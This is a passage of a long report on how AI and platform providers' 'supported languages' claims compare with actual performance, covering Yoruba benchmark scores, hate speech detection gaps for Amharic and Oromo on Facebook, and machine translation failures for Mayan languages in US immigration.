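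The smallest gaps are also uncertain because Anthropic left out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for any score. If Fable had failed to answer 1.7% of the Yoruba questions, counting them as wrong would lower its relative score from 98.5% to 96.8%. Haiku's 13-point gap is far too large for this to explain. All the scores come from the models' maximum effort setting, which a service that needs quick, cheap answers would probably not use.

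Global-MMLU tests reading and knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a model never has to write a sentence of Yoruba, which is usually harder than reading one. The exam also does not test speech, or whether the model refuses harmful requests in Yoruba as it does in English. Its questions are more carefully written than real messages, in which people often leave out Yoruba's tone marks.

Yoruba scores lowest in the table, but it is far from the least-resourced language in the world. The 15 languages do not include Odia, Irish or Amharic, or the smaller languages in which chat models tend to fail.

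### Interface, voice and model

"Supported languages" can mean the languages of a product's menus, its voice mode or the model itself, and people often confuse these. In *AI Is Rewriting the Internet. But in Whose Language?*, Castillo Parra and Dawson write that ChatGPT "officially supports 59" of the world's roughly 7,100 languages, which would be less than 1%.

That number matches the list in OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT*, a help article about the language of ChatGPT's menus. The mistake is understandable, because the list appears under the question "What languages do you support?" Its 59 languages do not include English, presumably because English is the default. Hebrew and Yoruba are also missing, so the list cannot show which languages the model handles.

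OpenAI's statement about the languages its models support is open-ended, much like Anthropic's. In its guidance for developers, OpenAI describes the models as optimised for English but able to handle a wide range of languages, and gives no list. The menus on its developer platform are only in English, but this does not indicate which languages the models support.

Claude's menus are available in ten languages, including two versions of Spanish, according to Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language*. Arabic is not one of them, although Fable's relative score in Arabic is 99.6%. Whatever the menu language, users can chat in "any language", a broader promise than the "most world languages" that Anthropic offers developers. Voice mode has a separate language setting because it also has to recognise and produce speech, and this setting matters more than the menus or the exam scores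 to a Yoruba speaker who cannot read.

Individual features can also have their own lists of supported languages. Google offers the Gemini side panel for its Chat app in eight languages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. The list for the Gemini models behind such features is much longer.

### Google's list, and a correction

Mukherjee and colleagues discuss official lists of supported languages in a footnote, which states that "no major provider provides such a list". This is wrong, and two of the five models they tested came from providers that do. Meta had published its list of 12 languages for Llama 4 in 2025. Google now lists 109 languages that all Gemini models can understand, and the models that produce text can also reply in them. Its earlier lists include *Available languages*, which named 38 languages for Gemini and dates from when Google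 still offered its older PaLM models.

In their main text, Mukherjee and colleagues make the narrower claim that the documentation gives no complete list for scoring a model's answers. This is easier to defend, since Meta's 12 languages are clearly not all that Llama 4 can write. Still, a comparison with the official lists would have been useful. Across all runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named only about a sixth as many languages as Google lists today, while Llama 4 Maverick named about 15 times as many as Meta lists. A deployer who relied on these answers would have underestimated official support for Gemini and greatly overestimated it for Llama.

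Google's list includes Irish, Odia, Amharic and Yoruba but not Oromo or Tigrinya. It gives no scores, and it applies to both Gemini 4 Argon, built for the hardest tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older model built for speed and low cost. If Google's models differ as much as Anthropic's do in Yoruba, one list cannot describe them all.

Google has a separate list of supported languages for its embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that a program can search it. Odia is on the Gemini list but not on the embedding list. A developer could therefore build an assistant that replies in Odia but has no official support for searching the Odia documents it needs.

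### Whether official support predicts results

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared official language support with translation quality. The study used COVID-19 texts that people had translated from English into 30 languages, about 2,000 sentences in each. It tested how well four models with downloadable weights translated in both directions. NLLB-200 and X-ALMA are translation systems, Aya-101 is a multilingual model from Cohere, and Llama 3.2 1B is a small general model from Meta.

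They measured quality with spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words so that it works across scripts. As a rule of thumb, they treated a score of 30 as the minimum for a translation to keep its usable meaning, and 50 as suitable for communicating with the public.

They conclude that quality is strongly associated with official support. The table shows their average scores for the languages that each model's developer lists as supported and for the languages it does not list.

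| Model | Languages listed | From English: listed | From English: unlisted | Into English: listed | Into English: unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 23 of 30 | 26.2 | 7.6 | 37.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 30 | 28.8 | 4.6 | 36.5 | 11.9 |
| X-ALMA | 13 of 30 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 21.6 | 2.9 |

NLLB-200 officially supports all 30 languages, so it allows no comparison.

For Aya-101 and Llama 3.2, a language's absence from the supported list was a strong sign that the model would perform poorly in it, but being listed was much weaker evidence of good performance. When translating from English, Aya-101 scored at least 30 in only eight of its 23 listed languages and reached 50 in none. It scored 9.0 in Somali and 14.5 in Marathi, both listed. Llama 3.2 scored 13.2 in Hindi, which Meta lists, and 26.7 in Indonesian, which Meta did not list at the time but does list for Llama 4.

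A single entry can also cover varieties that a model handles very differently. Aya-101's list, like Google's, treats Kurdish as one language. When translating from English, the model scored 17.4 in Kurmanji and 2.0 in Sorani, but it scored 27.9 when translating Sorani into English. It may have written its Sorani translations in the wrong script. Most Kurmanji writers use the Latin alphabet, while Sorani writers use a form of the Arabic one, and the model's Sorani output scored only 2.9 on chrF++, so it shared almost no letters with the reference translations.

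Aya-101's list of supported languages was a better guide to which languages the model could write than to which it could read. The model scored 4.7 when translating into Tigrinya, which is not on the list, and 26.7 when translating from Tigrinya into English. Some of this difference arises because any two English texts overlap, which raises the score for translations into English, but the pattern fits the other evidence that models can read more languages than they can write.

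The X-ALMA results are hard to believe. When translating from English, the model scored 1.9 in Spanish, which it supports, and 49.7 in Burmese, which it does not. When translating into English, it scored 53.1 for Spanish and 0.8 for Burmese. Some of NLLB-200's results are just as odd, including 5.6 for Spanish and 45.0 for Nigerian Fulfulde. For four languages, the study reports the same NLLB-200 score on two different measures, which suggests that someone copied figures into the wrong column. The evidence that official support predicts quality therefore comes mainly from Aya-101 and Llama 3.2.

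Even for those two models, the association does not mean that listing a language improves performance in it. Developers tend to list the languages for which they have the most data, and models tend to do better in those anyway. The tests also date from 2025 and include no commercial model, so they cannot show how well Google's list predicts Gemini 4's results.

### Official support and a different task

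A model that translates a language adequately can still fail at other tasks in it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos wrote 100 short emergency scenarios with the help of a chatbot and machine-translated them from English into 29 languages. They then had Llama 3.2 rate each scenario on a six-step scale from "not urgent" to "critical". The model gave a valid rating for at least 80% of the scenarios in only 14 of the 30 languages.

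In one scenario, a tornado has hit a city centre and search and rescue teams are critically needed. Llama 3.2 rated the urgency critical in English but low in Spanish, an officially supported language that the model translated into English fairly well. The model rated a major gas leak critical in English, high in Spanish and not urgent in Amharic.

Eight native speakers of Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi also rated the scenarios, half of them in English and half in their own language. Their ratings were mostly consistent across languages. The machine translations may have weakened some of the wording, so some errors may come from the translation rather than the model. But an aid agency would run the same risk if it machine-translated text before giving it to the model.

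A model's performance can also depend on the script people type in. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a study of six South Asian languages in which models were worse at judging urgency when the messages were in Latin letters. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script. Developers can do this for their own instructions, but they cannot make users do it. A model may therefore handle a service's messages poorly even if the provider lists their language as supported.

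### A closed list or an open statement

With a closed list, a deployer can check whether a language is supported and plan accordingly. A hospital considering Llama 4 can quickly confirm that Meta doesn't support Amharic, arrange an interpreter and tell patients why. It also knows that Meta has not promised to make the model safe in Amharic.

The restriction disadvantages speakers of languages that would have worked. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick to write a sentence in each language it had named, the language detector confirmed 134 of the languages at least once. Many of those sentences may have been poor, but more than 12 of the languages were probably good enough for some use. A library that wanted to sort book requests in Bengali would have to give up a model that might do this well, or fine-tune it and take on the safety work.

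An open statement leaves the library free to use Claude in any language, but the library, rather than Anthropic, then has to find out what Claude can do in that language. This would take time and speakers of the language, which are easier for a large company to find than for a small clinic. Anthropic gives deployers no score or warning for Oromo.

Meta's list is the safer guide for a high-stakes service that cannot run its own tests, because its main error is to leave out too many languages. Anthropic's approach is more useful to a developer who can test, and its separate scores for each model are better evidence than a bare list. Neither gives a deployer much evidence of how safely a model behaves in a particular language.

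Providers could combine the two approaches by publishing a list with scores for each model and task, and marking every other language as untested. The "strong" and "usable" tiers in *Muse Glimmer 30B* partly do this, though a deployer would still need to know what the model can be used for. An Oromo-speaking community would learn more from an "untested" label than from Oromo's absence from Google's list, which could mean that the models failed in Oromo or that nobody checked.

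## Amharic and Oromo: a platform without hate speech detection in its users' languages

Facebook let people in Ethiopia read and write posts in Amharic and Oromo before it had software to detect hate speech in either language. It therefore appeared to support both languages, although part of its safety system did not. Amharic uses the Ethiopic script and is the working language of the federal government. Oromo, also called Afan Oromo, uses the Latin script and is the country's most common first language.

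### What Facebook could detect in 2020 and 2021

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave US authorities a large set of internal company documents. According to a Reuters report that TechCentral carried that October, one document showed that in 2020 Facebook had no safety filter, or classifier, for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo.

Ethiopia was going through severe ethnic violence at the time. After the killing of the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa in mid-2020, at least 150 people died in riots, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia*. Facebook translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo only after these riots. In November 2020, a two-year war began between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region.

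The number of languages Facebook covered varied widely from one part of the product to another. The Reuters report gave these figures for October 2021:

| Part of the product | Languages covered |
|---|---|
| Posts that users write | more than 160 |
| Menus and prompts | more than 110 |
| Review by native speakers | more than 70 |
| Published rules | about half of the 110 |
| Automatic detection of hate speech | more than 50 |

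The Council on Foreign Relations says Facebook supported posts in 110 languages but could review them in 70. The gap was larger than this, because 110 was the number of languages Facebook's menus were available in, and people can post in any language they can type.

Facebook told Reuters that it now had technology to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo. Over the previous two years, it had also hired people who could review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali. It did not say how accurate the technology was and declined to say whether it required a minimum number of reviewers for each language. That same month, Reuters found Amharic posts on Facebook that called ethnic groups the enemy and threatened them with death.

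The Council on Foreign Relations states that Facebook still had no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia in late 2021, which contradicts the company's reply. Haugen's testimony to the US Senate that October supports the company on this point. According to *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026), she described classifiers for two of Ethiopia's six most widely spoken languages, presumably Amharic and Oromo.

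### Twelve violent adverts

In 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested how well Facebook detected hate speech in Amharic. For *'Now is the time to kill'*, it took 12 hateful messages that people had posted on Facebook and submitted them as adverts. Facebook reviews adverts before they appear, so the group could test the checks and delete the adverts before they were published. The messages targeted Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people in equal numbers. Some openly called for people to be killed or starved, and others compared people to animals.

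Facebook approved all 12 adverts. Users had already reported the original posts, and seven were no longer on the site, so Facebook was accepting adverts with some of the same messages it had apparently removed as posts.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that it should not have approved the adverts. It pointed to its investments in local staff and detection, and said that "both machines and people make mistakes". A week later, Global Witness submitted two more hateful messages in Amharic, and Facebook approved both within hours.

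Fourteen adverts are a small sample, but the result is hard to explain by bad luck. If Facebook's checks had a one-in-five chance of catching each advert, independently of the others, all 14 would get through only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴).

The test cannot show which component failed. Each advert was an image of text on a plain background, so software had to extract the Ethiopic characters before a classifier could score them. Facebook may have had a working Amharic classifier that never received the text. The test also included no matching English adverts, so it cannot show how much worse the Amharic checks were than the English ones.

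### How a post escapes the safety checks

Posting and moderation depend on different components. On a typical platform, a post goes through these steps:

1. The platform stores the post as Unicode characters, which works for any language that people can type.
2. A ranking system chooses whom to show it to, partly from clicks, comments and shares. It can count these without processing the language at all.
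3. A classifier scores the text, if the platform has one for that language.
4. If the score is high enough, the platform removes the post or sends it to a reviewer.

Without a classifier for Oromo, a hateful Oromo post goes through the first two steps like any other post but skips the last two. The same gap can arise in a chatbot, for example when a developer extends Llama 4 to a language that Meta does not list as supported. Meta leaves safety in those languages to the developer.

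Opening a product to a new language brings in users, so a platform has a commercial reason to do it. Building a hate speech classifier for that language lacks this incentive and requires labelled examples for training. Haugen said, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, that Facebook usually added a language to its moderation during a crisis and that even a minimal system could take a year to build.

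Without a classifier, a platform has to rely mainly on users to report posts, and it needs reviewers who can read them. People can also abuse the reporting system. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and people who answer hate speech online, and some described political groups organising mass reports against their opponents' posts. A platform that removed posts based on the number of reports could silence the people under attack.

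Facebook also experimented with "network-based" moderation, which looks for patterns associated with earlier harmful posts and needs little understanding of the language. This could help detect organised campaigns, but it is less suited to telling a threat from a news report about the threat, because that depends on what the words mean.

### Why the platform's figures hide the gap

Suppose people write a million posts in Oromo, of which 10,000 are hate speech. The platform has no Oromo classifier and nobody reports the posts, so it removes none of them. Its rate of wrongful removals is therefore 0%, even though all 10,000 hate speech posts stay up.

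Meta publishes such a figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, where it says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. The 10,000 missed posts in the example would only make this figure look better, because they count as items that Meta did not wrongly remove.

Another common measure is the share of removed items that the platform found before anyone reported them. Meta's figure for scam adverts in 2025 was 92%. Hateful posts that stay online don't affect this measure either, because it counts only removed items.

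Meta's best measure for finding missed posts is *prevalence*, an estimate of how much of what people view breaks a rule. People label a sample of content, so the estimate can include posts that the classifiers missed, provided that someone who knows the language labels them. But the published highlights give global figures. If Oromo posts made up 0.1% of all views and 5% of those views were of hate speech, they would add:

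0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points

Meta rounds prevalence to the nearest 0.01 percentage points, so even a severe problem in Oromo could be too small to change the reported figure. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If that AI has the same language gaps as the systems that remove posts, it could miss the same hate speech.

Chala examined what Meta, X and TikTok publish about moderation and found no error rates for Ethiopian languages. Meta could show the gap by publishing how many posts in each language its classifiers did not score.

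### The 2026 audit

In September 2026, Chala published an audit of three classifiers that developers outside the big platforms can use. Chala did not test Meta's own systems, which outsiders cannot access.

Chala collected 951 public posts in Amharic and Oromo, written between 2020 and 2025, from Facebook, X and TikTok. The posts concern events such as the Tigray war, Hachalu Hundessa's killing and COVID-19. Two people independently labelled each post and then settled their disagreements. Chala excluded the posts that did not fit the categories, which left 838 (470 in Amharic and 368 in Oromo). Of these, 597 were hate speech. The other 241 were neutral or *counter-speech*, which challenges or corrects hate speech.

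The first classifier was Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is. It supports neither language, so Chala tested it on the original posts and on English translations made by people. The second was AfroXLMR, a model for African languages, which Chala trained further on Amharic examples from AfriHate, a collection of labelled hate speech. The third was a version of mBERT that another developer had trained to detect hate speech in Amharic.

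The audit uses three standard measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that really are hate speech, and *recall* is the share of hate speech that the classifier flags. *F1* combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

TP is the number of hateful posts the classifier flagged, FP the number of non-hateful posts it flagged, and FN the number of hateful posts it missed. AfroXLMR flagged 212 of the 331 hateful Amharic posts, missed 119, and flagged 20 posts that were not hateful. Its precision was 212 / 232 = 0.91, its recall 212 / 331 = 0.64, and its F1 0.75.

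| Classifier | Language | Posts scored | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, original text | Both | 0 of 838 | – | – | – |
| Perspective, English translation | Amharic | 409 of 470 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Perspective, English translation | Oromo | 278 of 368 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR | Oromo | 368 of 368 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
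| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 470 of 470 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Perspective returned an unsupported-language error for every original post. This is better than turning Irish into fluent English, as Whisper did. The failure goes unnoticed only if a platform's software treats a missing score as a pass.

Translation got around the language gap but did not make Perspective useful. The tool flagged 52 of the 502 hateful posts it scored, an overall recall of 10%. Another 95 hateful posts had no score. The supplement to *From Detection to Counterspeech* explains that posts without a score do not count towards precision, recall or F1. Counting those 95 as missed lowers overall recall to 9%.

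The threshold may be part of the problem. Chala counted a post as flagged if Perspective scored it at least 0.50 out of 1. None of the flagged posts were harmless, so a lower threshold might have caught more hate speech while flagging few harmless posts. Perspective also measures toxicity rather than hate speech, and a classifier trained mostly on insults might give a low score to a calmly worded call to drive out an ethnic group. Chala's interviewees add that Ethiopian hate speech often uses proverbs, religious phrases and coded references, which can lose their force in English.

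Amharic mBERT's published F1 was 0.92 on data similar to its training examples, but the model scored 0.68 in this evaluation. A platform that relied on the published score would have expected far fewer errors.

### What the scores can and cannot establish

The recall figures support the audit's main conclusion that these classifiers miss much hate speech. Even the best one missed 36% of it in Amharic, and AfroXLMR missed 83% in Oromo.

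The F1 scores are harder to interpret because 70% of the Amharic posts were hate speech. A program that flagged every Amharic post would be useless, but it would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.83, which is higher than AfroXLMR's 0.75.

The large share of hate speech in the audit also raises precision. AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 20 of the 139 Amharic posts that were not hate speech, or 14%. With the same error rates on 10,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, it would correctly flag 64 posts and wrongly flag about 1,420, so only 4% of the flagged posts would be hate speech. Precision on a live platform should be higher than this, because everyday posts about football or family are probably easier to classify than the political posts in the audit. But Chala's finding that wrongful flags were comparatively rare may not hold there.

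Chala trained AfroXLMR only on the Amharic part of AfriHate, so the Oromo result shows how an Amharic classifier performs on Oromo posts. A classifier trained on Oromo examples might do much better. Chala attributes the model's poor recall to a lack of data and writes that AfriHate has no training data for Oromo, but the same article describes AfriHate as covering 15 African languages, including Amharic and Oromo.

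AfroXLMR was a very poor classifier of Oromo, but its output was related to the text. It flagged 17% of the hateful Oromo posts and only about 3% of the others, perhaps because of names or loanwords that Amharic and Oromo share. Perspective did not support the languages of the original posts.

Two features of the data affect recall in opposite directions. Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably made hate speech harder to detect, but leaving out ambiguous posts made the task easier. The labellers' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.97 on the three categories the audit used. It was 0.79 when the supplement included all 951 posts and further categories such as "ambiguous" and "misinformation".

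### Errors on counter-speech

Most of the posts that the two Amharic classifiers wrongly flagged were counter-speech (17 of 20 for AfroXLMR and 20 of 29 for mBERT). People who answer hate speech often quote it, so their posts contain many of the same words. Henok, one of the people Chala interviewed, thought the systems detect "the sensitive words but not the purpose of the post".

These counts are small, but they don't seem to result simply from most of the harmless posts being counter-speech. According to Chala, mBERT flagged 56% of hate speech and almost as large a share of counter-speech. At about that rate, twenty errors would mean that roughly 40 of the 139 harmless posts were counter-speech, which would make counter-speech much more likely to be flagged than neutral posts.

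A platform that adds an Amharic classifier could therefore still leave much of the hate speech online and remove replies to it. Some of Chala's interviewees already paraphrase hate speech or avoid certain phrases because they expect a platform to penalise them. Having Amharic-speaking reviewers check flagged posts before they are removed would prevent many wrongful removals, but the platform would have to pay them.

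### What is known about the link to violence

There is strong evidence that Facebook had no Amharic or Oromo hate speech classifier in 2020 and that it approved the violent adverts in 2022. How much this contributed to violence is disputed.

The best-known case is that of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. In October 2021, Facebook posts accused him of links to the Tigrayan forces. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead (Gathimba 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Some of the posts included his photo and address, and Facebook ignored his son's requests to remove them, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, a legal non-profit that supports the son's lawsuit against Meta.

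The order of events suggests that the posts encouraged the killers, but it does not prove that the killers read them or would otherwise have left him alone. The missing classifiers also only partly explain why the posts stayed up. By October 2021, Facebook was telling journalists that it could detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, and a hate speech classifier might not flag a photo and an address. If Facebook ignored the son's requests, its reporting process, which did not depend on a classifier, also failed.

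Facebook's contribution to the riots and the war is even harder to establish. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a description of the 2020 riots as "supercharged" by hate speech on Facebook. The conflicts also had political causes, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many deaths better moderation would have prevented. This does not excuse the missing classifiers, because Facebook knew that it could not detect hate speech in two major languages of a country where ethnic violence was already under way.

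### The lawsuit in Kenya

Meareg Amare's son Abrham sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian who works for Amnesty International, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They chose Kenya because a contractor in Nairobi was reviewing Facebook posts from the region. They allege that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts during the Tigray war. Foxglove reports that, among other things, they want the court to order Meta to employ enough moderators in the relevant languages, set up a fund for victims and apologise.

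Meta argued that it is not a Kenyan company, that the alleged harm occurred outside Kenya, and that its terms of service send such disputes to US courts. In April 2025, the High Court rejected these arguments and let the case proceed, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The court ruled only on whether it could hear the case and left the allegations for a panel of at least three judges to decide.

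One question for that panel is whether the platform's algorithms discriminate between regions, in breach of the constitutional right to equality. If the judges find that they do, a company could be held liable in Kenya for protecting users of some languages better than users of others.

Meta appealed to the Court of Appeal, and Foxglove was still waiting for a result after a hearing in Nairobi in mid-2026. Gathimba reports that the High Court was due to consider on 12 November whether the claimants could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Almost four years after the claimants filed the case, no court has decided whether Meta is liable.

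### Meta's coverage today

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced more advanced AI moderation systems that work in languages "spoken by 98% of people online", compared with about 80 languages before. It plans to introduce them over the next few years as each one outperforms its current methods, and to rely less on outside moderation companies.

The 98% figure does not show that the new systems cover Oromo. With about six billion people online, the remaining 2% would be about 120 million people, more than all the Oromo speakers in the world. The figure may also count people by their second language, in which case an Oromo speaker who knows Amharic would count as covered. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) repeats the percentage but does not list the languages or give scores for any of them.

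Even in a language it covers, Meta may not proactively look for hate speech. It now focuses its proactive checks on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. An Oromo speaker might be well protected from scams while hateful posts stay online until someone reports them.

Before it uses a new system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. For Oromo, the quality of this check depends on the Oromo-speaking reviewers Meta has. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that Meta had consistently refused to say how many moderators it had in countries where English is not the main language (*Facebook's system approved dehumanizing hate speech*). The number of moderators is an urgent question again because, according to Gathimba, the truce that ended the Tigray war has collapsed.

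### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and offers no help with moving to a replacement.

Perspective API's gaps mattered to AI research as well as to the websites that used it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, and found that AI researchers had used its scores to label data, filter training text and grade the resulting models. It also found that results shifted when Google retrained the underlying model without notice.

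Chala collected the Perspective scores in June 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat that part of the audit after December. Researchers can still use the published posts and labels to test whichever tools replace Perspective.

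## Mam, K'iche' and Q'anjob'al: translation tools in US immigration

Mam, K'iche' and Q'anjob'al are Mayan languages of Guatemala written in the Latin alphabet. People who speak one usually cannot understand the others, so software that handles Mam does not help a K'iche' speaker. US immigration officials now rely partly on translation software, and much of it supports none of the three.

### Demand for interpreters

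By 2019, Mam, K'iche' and Q'anjob'al were each among the 25 most common languages in US immigration courts, according to *Anyone speak K'iche' or Mam?*, a New York Times report carried by WRAL. In one year, Mam ranked ninth, ahead of French. *A Translation Crisis at the Border*, a New Yorker article reposted by CSEM, reports that US authorities had caught 250,000 Guatemalan migrants at the Mexican border in a year. At least half were Mayan, and many spoke little or no Spanish.

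Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people, depends on a contractor for interpreters of Indigenous languages. In its language plan, ICE (2020) counted 329 requests for Mam in the 2019 financial year, 328 for K'iche' and 145 for Q'anjob'al. The contractor found an interpreter for 97% of Spanish requests, more than half of the Mam and K'iche' requests, and no more than half of the Q'anjob'al requests. ICE blamed the unfilled requests on a shortage of people who speak both English and an Indigenous language and who meet its clearance and citizenship rules.

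These counts include only the requests that officers made, so they leave out anyone an officer mistook for a Spanish speaker. In the same plan, ICE said it would study whether machine translation could supplement its interpreters.

### The tools and their languages

Officials were already using translation software by then. In 2019, the news outlet ProPublica found that immigration officials had instructions to check refugees' social media with Google Translate, according to a 2023 article by the news site Context. Officials also had instructions to use free programs such as Google Translate or Microsoft Translator to communicate with people in detention, according to Futurism's summary of a 2023 Guardian report.

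Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use an app called CBP Translate, which runs on Google's translation service, according to *Machine Translation at the Border*. A separate app, CBP One, was for the public. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2021) describes it as a single portal to CBP's services, launched in October 2020. In 2023, the Biden administration made an appointment through CBP One the main route to asylum at the southern border. The app's menus were in English, Spanish and Haitian Creole, so a Mam speaker needed Spanish or a helper before meeting an official. The Trump administration ended the appointments in January 2025, and the app is now called CBP Link, according to AILA's *DHS Publishes Privacy Impact Assessment for the CBP Link App* (2025).

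ICE's main known tool, "Real-Time Language Translation Services", is newer. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE built it with Microsoft Azure and uses it in immigration interviews. The department's July 2026 inventory gives June 2025 as the tool's deployment date, although the January version still listed it as not yet deployed. The inventory classifies the tool as "high-impact", which requires ICE to test it and provide safeguards. Just Security noted that the department had earlier decided the tool did not affect people's rights, partly because ICE would not use it alone for vital materials.

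| Tool | Users | Known use | Mayan languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Officials, including border agents | 2019 to at least 2024 | None in May 2022; four by mid-2026, including Mam |
| CBP Translate | CBP officers | By 2023 | Probably the same as Google's service |
| CBP One | Asylum seekers | 2020 to 2025 | None |
| ICE's Azure tool | ICE officers | Since June 2025 | Probably only Yucatec Maya |

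The evidence that border agents use Google Translate comes from a CBP official whom FedScoop quoted in 2024. Google Translate had no Mayan languages in May 2022, according to Bloomberg Línea's *Google Translate Adds 3 South American Indigenous Languages* (2022). In June 2024, Google added 110 languages, including Q'eqchi', another Mayan language of Guatemala (Caswell, *110 new languages are coming to Google Translate*, 2024). A volunteer-edited directory now lists four Mayan languages with any commercial machine translation: Mam, Q'eqchi', Yucatec Maya and Kaqchikel (Machine Translate, *Mayan*). It lists Google Translate as supporting all four, and has no entry for K'iche' or Q'anjob'al.

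Microsoft's list of languages for Azure's translation service includes Yucatec Maya, a language of Mexico, and Klingon in two scripts, but not the Guatemalan languages Mam, K'iche' and Q'anjob'al. ICE may have added languages, but if it uses the standard list, its tool cannot translate interviews in any of these three.

Google supports Mam, but it is unclear which variety. The language has 23 recognised dialects, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Caswell explains that Google favours the most widely used variety of a language, and that its Romani output mixes in elements of several others. Many Mayan speakers also cannot read their own language, so they need a tool that recognises and produces speech, and a language's inclusion in a list of text translators does not show that such a tool exists.

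### When the language is missing

In the summer of 2018, a US Border Patrol agent accused Mario Perez Domingo, a Guatemalan asylum seeker, of using a false birth certificate for his two-year-old daughter. The agent asked him repeatedly, in Spanish, whether he was her father, but Domingo spoke only Mam and could not understand the question. The agent separated them, and they were reunited only weeks later, after a DNA test and confirmation from the Guatemalan consulate, according to the Center for American Progress's *Improving Language Access in the U.S. Asylum System*.

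The agent did not get an interpreter, although CBP's language plan tells agents to call one when nobody present speaks the person's language. No software failed in this case. A rough Mam translation tool might have been enough for a yes-or-no question about a child, but the agent would first have needed to realise that Domingo did not speak Spanish.

Problems can continue after officials identify the language, as another case in the WRAL report shows. A woman named Antonio de Pascual had her first hearing in San Diego postponed because no interpreter was available. When the hearing took place, the judge asked through an interpreter what language she spoke, and she replied, "The reason why I left my country?" The misunderstandings continued for 50 minutes. Antonio de Pascual cannot read, and afterwards her 12-year-old son, who speaks Q'anjob'al and limited Spanish, put the court papers in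 his backpack and planned to phone lawyers for her.

This was also a failure of human interpreting. Courts often need a *relay*, in which one interpreter translates the judge's English into Spanish and another translates the Spanish into the Mayan language, and each step can add errors. Another Q'anjob'al speaker in San Diego waited more than a year for a new hearing date.

Detainees could still be left without an interpreter in 2025. Mission Local describes a speaker of a Mayan language, whom it calls Elias Gonzales (a pseudonym), who spent two months in ICE detention without an interpreter to explain his legal documents. He may also be legally deaf, which would limit the use of any phone interpreter or speech tool. ICE's contracts in principle gave it access to interpreters for 135 languages, including Indigenous ones (ICE (2025)).

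### Errors in supported languages

Carlos, a Brazilian asylum seeker who spoke to Context under a pseudonym, speaks Portuguese, one of the best-supported languages in machine translation, but he cannot read. In immigration detention in California, he dictated his asylum application into a tablet, and an app translated it. The resulting form had the wrong names for his city and state, and some sentences were reversed.

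Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with him, believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to secure release. He got out in May 2020 after six months in detention. Context does not quote the court's reasons, so the errors may not have been decisive.

Some mistranslated text still makes sense. One woman described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but was her colloquial term for her father. According to Futurism, the app translated this as "boss", and officials denied her application. In an Afghan woman's application, the software changed every "I" to "we", and officials rejected it too (Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*).

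All three cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators who see cases after something has gone wrong. The cases therefore show that these errors happen, but not how often. One of the network's translators estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of his own Afghan asylum cases.

### Noticing and appealing the failure

A missing language is usually easier to notice than a mistranslation. An officer who finds no K'iche' setting knows that the tool cannot help. When the tool mistranslates *mi jefe*, the officer sees a clear English sentence and has no reason to doubt it, and the applicant cannot check the English. Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a think tank, told Context that errors easily go uncaught when the applicant speaks only one language, and Carlos could not have checked even the Portuguese text.

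The advantage disappears if the person appears to speak Spanish. The Center for American Progress reports that some speakers of Indigenous languages answer yes when an agent asks whether they speak Spanish, even if they did not understand the question. Some are afraid of an armed officer or ashamed of their Spanish, and others think speaking Spanish will help them stay. The interview then produces a Spanish or English record that looks normal, so a support gap can lead to the same kind of false record as a mistranslation.

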